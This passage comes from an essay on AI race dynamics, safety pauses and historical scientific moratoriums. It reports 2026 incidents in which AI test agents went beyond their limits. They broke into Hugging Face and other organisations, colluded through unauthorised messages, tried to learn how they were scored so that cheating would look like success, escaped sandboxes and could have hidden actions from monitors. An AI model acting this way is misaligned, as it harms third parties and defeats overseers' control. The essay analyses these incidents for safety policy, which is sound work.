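
In an interview that Slate Star Codex reproduces, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, and Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. When the interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr Evil", Altman replied that many AIs would be more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than a single, far more powerful AI would be. *Should AI Be Open?* objects that publishing everything would let the most careless person in the world set the pace. OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable models.

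Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to focus more on safety. Tallinn led its first big investment round, worth $124 million. In a 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who focus on safety to be among the leaders.

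OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the one before, but it also added a competitor.

### Did these companies speed up the race?

The clearest evidence that AI developers worried about a disaster sped up the competition comes from late 2022. Google had already built a chatbot but had not released it to the general public. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring and was holding it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Satya Nadella, who runs OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Anthropic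 released Claude in March.

In the Salon article, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that people who fear AI have done more than anyone else to speed it up, by founding and funding companies and by popularizing the idea of AGI. Torres thinks there would probably be no race today without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best known of these people. Torres quotes Altman, who wrote in 2023, partly to tease him, that Yudkowsky had interested many researchers in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

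The events of 2022 show that OpenAI brought forward the release of chatbots that already existed. They are much weaker evidence that nobody would have built chatbots without companies founded out of concern about extinction. Google researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, computing was getting cheaper, and companies such as Meta, which had no such founding concern, were investing heavily in AI.

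Defenders of the companies can also point to changes in the industry's norms. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones, and in 2024 sixteen companies promised governments they would do the same. A company without a leading model would probably have had less influence. But these policies are voluntary, and a competitor can copy the wording without taking the same care.

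### Why is it hard for one company to slow down?

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would be better off cooperating.

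Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 4 and the other nothing. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain only 1 each.

If the companies' own warnings are right, the situation is different, because a disaster would hurt the winner too. Suppose any racing, by one company or both, creates a danger that lowers each company's payoff by 2. Racing alone would then be worth 2, less than the 3 from slowing down together. Each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and would still race if it didn't. Inspections that showed each company what the other was doing might be enough to get both to slow down. In the first case, the companies would also need penalties or some other change to their payoffs.

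A race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found this effect when they modelled a race in which teams can go faster by taking less care. They also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams.

The same problem exists between countries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

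### Does safety research speed up AI?

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They hoped it would help developers to give AI goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred one such model's answers to those of an ordinary version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, so safety research helped to create the product that sped up the AI race.

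Christiano argued in 2023 that the work had still been worthwhile. He thought that companies would probably have found other ways to make their models useful, and that researchers need simple methods that work before they can study how those methods fail.

A technology can become more useful and safer at the same time. Air brakes allowed American trains to run faster and carry more, yet far fewer railway workers died after Congress made air brakes and automatic couplings compulsory in 1893.

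Whether a safety method that also speeds up development reduces the overall risk depends on how much time is lost. Suppose each extra year of research before a dangerous system arrives lowers its risk by one percentage point. A safety method that lowers the risk by two points but brings the system forward by a year still reduces the risk by one point overall. If it brings the system forward by three years, it increases the risk by one point.

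Some kinds of safety research are less likely to have this effect. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes how he came to doubt his own work on AI and even considered taking his book on neural networks offline. He now favours advancing safety and capability together, with special attention to the kinds of safety that the market won't supply or may oppose. Companies have a commercial reason to make a chatbot polite and obedient, so they will pay for that research anyway. They have less reason to pay for outside audits, which could delay a release and do little to make the product more attractive.

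### When tests of danger caused harm

In 1978 scientists in Birmingham, England, were studying viruses that might have threatened the eradication of smallpox. Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building, caught smallpox, almost certainly from their laboratory. She was the last person known to die of the disease. In 2026 AI companies had similar accidents while testing whether their models could attack computer systems.

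OpenAI ran its tests to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release. It weakened the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The tests used agents, which were copies of the models that could act on a computer. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. In July they got online, began to cooperate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained "limited private data" from Hugging Face and copied some private test material to a public page. They also broke into a few accounts on other services.

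OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, but an outside inquiry found a slightly different motive. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged unauthorised messages and about 700 joined the attack. The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could make cheating look like success. OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores.

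The test itself probably contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when one team noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet use. But the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

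Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the inquiry and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment. They did not examine how far the break-in had spread or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so they can't confirm OpenAI's account of the damage.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. In the worst case, a model took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model put harmful software on a public site, where it stayed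 for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on how the tests were set up, but later evidence suggests this explanation is incomplete. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that a review by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found another incident from July, in which the Mythos 5 model tried and failed to attack a real software project. When investigators reran the test and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it often continued, so a better description of the test would not have been enough to stop it.

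Similar events continued in October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in which agents from an outside safety test probed Epoch's website or impersonated its staff. The agents did not get any private data.

The known harm from all these incidents was limited, so none of them meets the conditions of the road-to-hell problem. They are also a poor reason to stop testing, since a developer that didn't test its models would learn what they could do only after releasing them. But they show that a test can be as dangerous as the system it examines. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security as any other place where its models run.

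### Mistakes, incentives and excuses

The proverb about good intentions covers at least three different explanations. People may be mistaken about the danger. They may understand it but have strong incentives to carry on. Or they may persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is also best for the world. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| What happens | Mistaken belief | Bad incentives | Self-serving reasoning |
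|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence shows more danger | They change course | They admit the danger and carry on | They find a new reason to carry on |
| Competitors offer a deal to slow down, with inspections | They see no need for it | They accept | They keep finding fault with it |
| People with nothing to gain study the same evidence | Many make the same mistake | They agree about the danger | They disagree with the insiders |

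Rotblat seems to have acted on a mistaken belief, since he left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Anthropic also made a mistake when it assumed its tests were offline, and it stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of the problem. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the tests that reached Epoch AI's website in October, because the July incidents were well known by then.

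Some AI researchers understand the danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted that comment, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The two men had similar evidence and agreed about the danger, so a mistake about it can't explain why one stayed and the other left. Hubinger may be right that Anthropic makes the outcome better, or he may believe it partly because he works there, and we can't tell which from his statement alone.

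The petition's 1,200 signatures fit the incentives explanation, because the signatories asked for limits on their own employers as well as on competitors. The companies' lobbying is a better test, because supporting a real law commits them to more than supporting a general idea. In a post that Axios quotes, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they publicly support. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company held back only by its competitors should welcome an audit that applied to all of them. OpenAI could reply that a law in one state doesn't bind every competitor, but its position on an equally strict national law would test that reply.

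Self-serving reasoning is the hardest of the three to detect, because the people doing it are usually sincere. A company can check for it by writing down in advance what evidence would make it stop, and letting outsiders judge whether that evidence has appeared. If the company then changes the standard just as it is about to fail it, and can point to no new facts, the change is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

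## When has restraint worked, and how can mistakes be kept correctable?

Scientists have sometimes stopped promising work before it hurt anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten other American researchers published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made in a laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. No one is known to have violated the moratorium.

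Whether people will hold back from other technologies depends at least on how many of them have to agree, what they give up by doing so, whether others can see a violation, and whether a pause produces useful knowledge.

### Recombinant DNA

Berg had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He dropped the plan when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. The 1974 letter covered experiments like this one, and any that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance.

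In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. They also adopted the biologist Sydney Brenner's suggestion to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss then bred a strain that bursts without a chemical that is scarce in the gut. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

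The moratorium delayed researchers by about seven months, but the rules that followed set some of them back further. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to work on the human insulin gene under the strictest containment conditions. The new company Genentech avoided those conditions by using synthetic DNA, and produced human insulin first.

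The field was small and open enough for people to notice when someone broke the rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a carrier for DNA before NIH had certified it. Word got out, and the team destroyed its material. But outsiders could not monitor secret laboratories. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was starting a hidden programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

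The best evidence about the danger came after the moratorium. Researchers fed mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and none of the mice became infected. NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. The pause had given scientists time to design precautions for doing such experiments safely.

### Risky virus research

In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether bird flu might start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus might start one if it escaped. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

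The American government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories. It stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Only one funder had to agree, but the pause didn't bind foreign governments or private companies. It halted 21 projects, though NIH later let ten continue.

Officials also had trouble deciding which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH staff asked about bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, which the American group EcoHealth Alliance was funding with an NIH grant. They decided that the pause did not apply. In 2021 NIH said that one of the altered viruses had made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the Covid virus to have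 caused the pandemic.

During the pause, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages but found little good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Laboratories could have collected such data during the pause without handling dangerous viruses. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a review process, which examined only a handful of projects in its first few years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to stop funding dangerous research of this type again while they wrote stricter rules.

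### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. If the girls have children, they may pass on the changes. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

Eighteen scientists called in 2019 for a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, but governments never agreed to one. Many countries already had their own bans. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. By the end of 2025 nobody else had publicly reported such a birth.

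Most families lose little if doctors don't edit embryos, because couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Violations are hard to detect, though. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy months before the birth. Mello told him that he disapproved but did not speak out publicly.

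Research continued on embryos that nobody intended to implant, and it strengthened the case for waiting. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported that cutting one gene often made an embryo lose part or all of the chromosome carrying that gene.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. These would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, such as right-handed amino acids instead of left-handed ones. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, as do the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check. They might therefore fail to stop mirror bacteria, and a release might be impossible to reverse.

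Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Few laboratories have the necessary skills. Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up the project and helped write the warning. Drug researchers lose little without mirror cells, since they can make useful mirror molecules chemically.

The warning came before any industry depended on the technology, which Collingridge thought was rare. But scientists still have to decide how early to stop. At meetings in 2025 they disagreed about whether to ban building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would help chemists make drugs but also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell.

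### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, but no leading company announced one. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he set up his own AI company.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause then would have made little sense. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. His company would have had to stop work, which gave him a reason to dislike the idea, but the objection is fair. Gans made a similar point about the letter.

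In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was easy to keep while the models were weak, but Anthropic loosened it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

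OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work later that year. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also halted some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned runs stayed on hold after that while smaller ones continued. Anthropic announced in August that it had stopped outside cyber tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

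OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The company says it found no escape route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

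Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs. Eleven days was long enough to fix known holes in a network, but finding out why models try to escape, and how to train them not to, could take much longer.

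On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next pause, which did not follow an accident. The company had put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety, security and related work, that more than 100 other employees were following them, and that the company had dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time but not all of it. He said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

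### A speed limit for AI

Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His September essay proposed three steps for slowing down. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and a pace, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

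He thinks spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Anthropic's first commitment is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this waiting period could get longer.

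In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer of a 14-day wait almost laughably small. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei hopes for. Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Six 90-day waits would add almost 18 months, if companies could not make up the time in other ways.

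The length of a fixed wait also doesn't depend on what researchers find during it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested checkpoints as well. A company whose model reached a certain level of ability would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before going further. This is closer to Asilomar's approach, because the length of the delay depends on the evidence.

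OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, though its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company did not name a penalty for breaking the limits or anyone to verify that developers kept to them.

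The voluntary promises are also weak on verification. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised in September to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will matter much unless somebody can act on a bad result.

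The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same problem. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. None of the four safeguards requires a company to stop training a model or withdraw one.

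The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about that time, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

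### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Who had to agree | Cost of restraint | Could others see a violation? | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small field and its funders | Months of delay | Usually, in open laboratories | Ways to do the experiments safely |
| Risky virus research, 2014–17 | One government | 21 projects halted at first | Only in work it funded | A risk assessment with poor accident data |
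| Heritable editing, since 2018 | Scientists and clinics worldwide | Low for most families | Only if someone talks | Editing can damage chromosomes |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A few specialist laboratories | Low so far | Probably, while the work needs rare skills | Too early to tell |
| Leading AI models, 2026 | A few companies, then other countries | High | Only where companies admit outsiders | Security flaws, found within days |

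Restraint lasted longest where it cost little money. Mirror bacteria and edited babies have few customers, while AI companies that hold back give up revenue and possibly their lead. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of other differences, and they leave out moratoriums that collapsed early and attracted little attention. The Montreal Protocol succeeded against a large industry once companies had substitutes to sell, so high cost doesn't make restraint impossible.

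One advantage with AI is that only a few companies can currently train the most capable models. What was learned in September also suggests that short pauses can be useful when developers know what they want to test.

### Would a pause push the work elsewhere?

The most common objection to a pause is that less careful people will continue the work. This has happened to some extent with restrictions on heritable editing. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up that hopes to edit embryos, was looking at countries that might allow it, including the United Arab Emirates. But displaced work does not always move somewhere more dangerous. Gilbert's team, for example, left Harvard for a laboratory with stricter containment.

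The main worry about slowing AI development is China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would slow down only if doing so did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

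This condition makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each learn about the other's accidents but does not limit what either builds.

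Another objection is that companies may rush when a pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, a company could train a model with 16 times as much computing power as its last one. Without the pause, it might first have built models with two, four and eight times as much, and testers could have learned from each. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them, so the jump might be smaller. A limit that rose in steps would also avoid most of the jump.

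### Five ways to keep errors correctable

People who do go ahead can still make it easier to correct their mistakes.

One way to keep mistakes correctable is to release a technology in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before each step. It found no strong evidence of misuse. But two young researchers published their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI did, so the company did not fully control the pace.

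Stages also have to last longer than the harm takes to appear. If the number of users doubles every T months and a harm takes D months to show, use will have grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

before anyone notices. With a doubling every month and a delay of six months, that is 64 times as many users. No practical stage would have been long enough for CFCs. Staged release also does nothing about accidents inside a company, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Musk's response to Amodei has the same gap. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

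Containment aims to keep a technology in one place while people study it. It can delay the release of something that reproduces, but it can't reverse an escape. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in fenced pens on Wardang Island, off the south coast. The virus escaped to the mainland, probably on flies, and killed millions of rabbits within months. The government already wanted fewer rabbits, so the escape did much less harm than it might have.

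Designers can also limit how far a technology spreads if it escapes. American hatcheries put grass carp eggs under high pressure, which gives the fish an extra set of chromosomes and makes them sterile. Many states allow only these fish. But other states have allowed fertile ones, and grass carp now breed in rivers that flow into Lake Erie. Sterility would not help with a chemical that doesn't reproduce but lasts for a century, or with published AI weights.

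Monitoring works best when people decide beforehand what result will make them stop. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. A large American trial tested whether the drugs did so, and its monitoring board set a limit for harm before it saw the results. The trial crossed that limit in 1989, when 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The board stopped that part of the trial, and doctors then prescribed the drugs much less.

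Monitoring could not bring back the patients who had already died, and it cannot protect against a harm that kills everyone at once or keeps growing after people stop causing it. A stated limit also has to be hard to change. The board's members had no stake in selling the drugs, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own promise to pause.

If people keep an older system, they can return to it when the new one fails. By 1970 most American corn had a trait that saved seed companies from removing tassels by hand. The trait also made the corn vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop. The companies still had the older breeding lines and replaced most of the vulnerable seed within about two years. Similarly, OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o within days because it had kept the model.

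An old system can take over a new one's job, but it can't remove what the new one has already released, such as CFCs.
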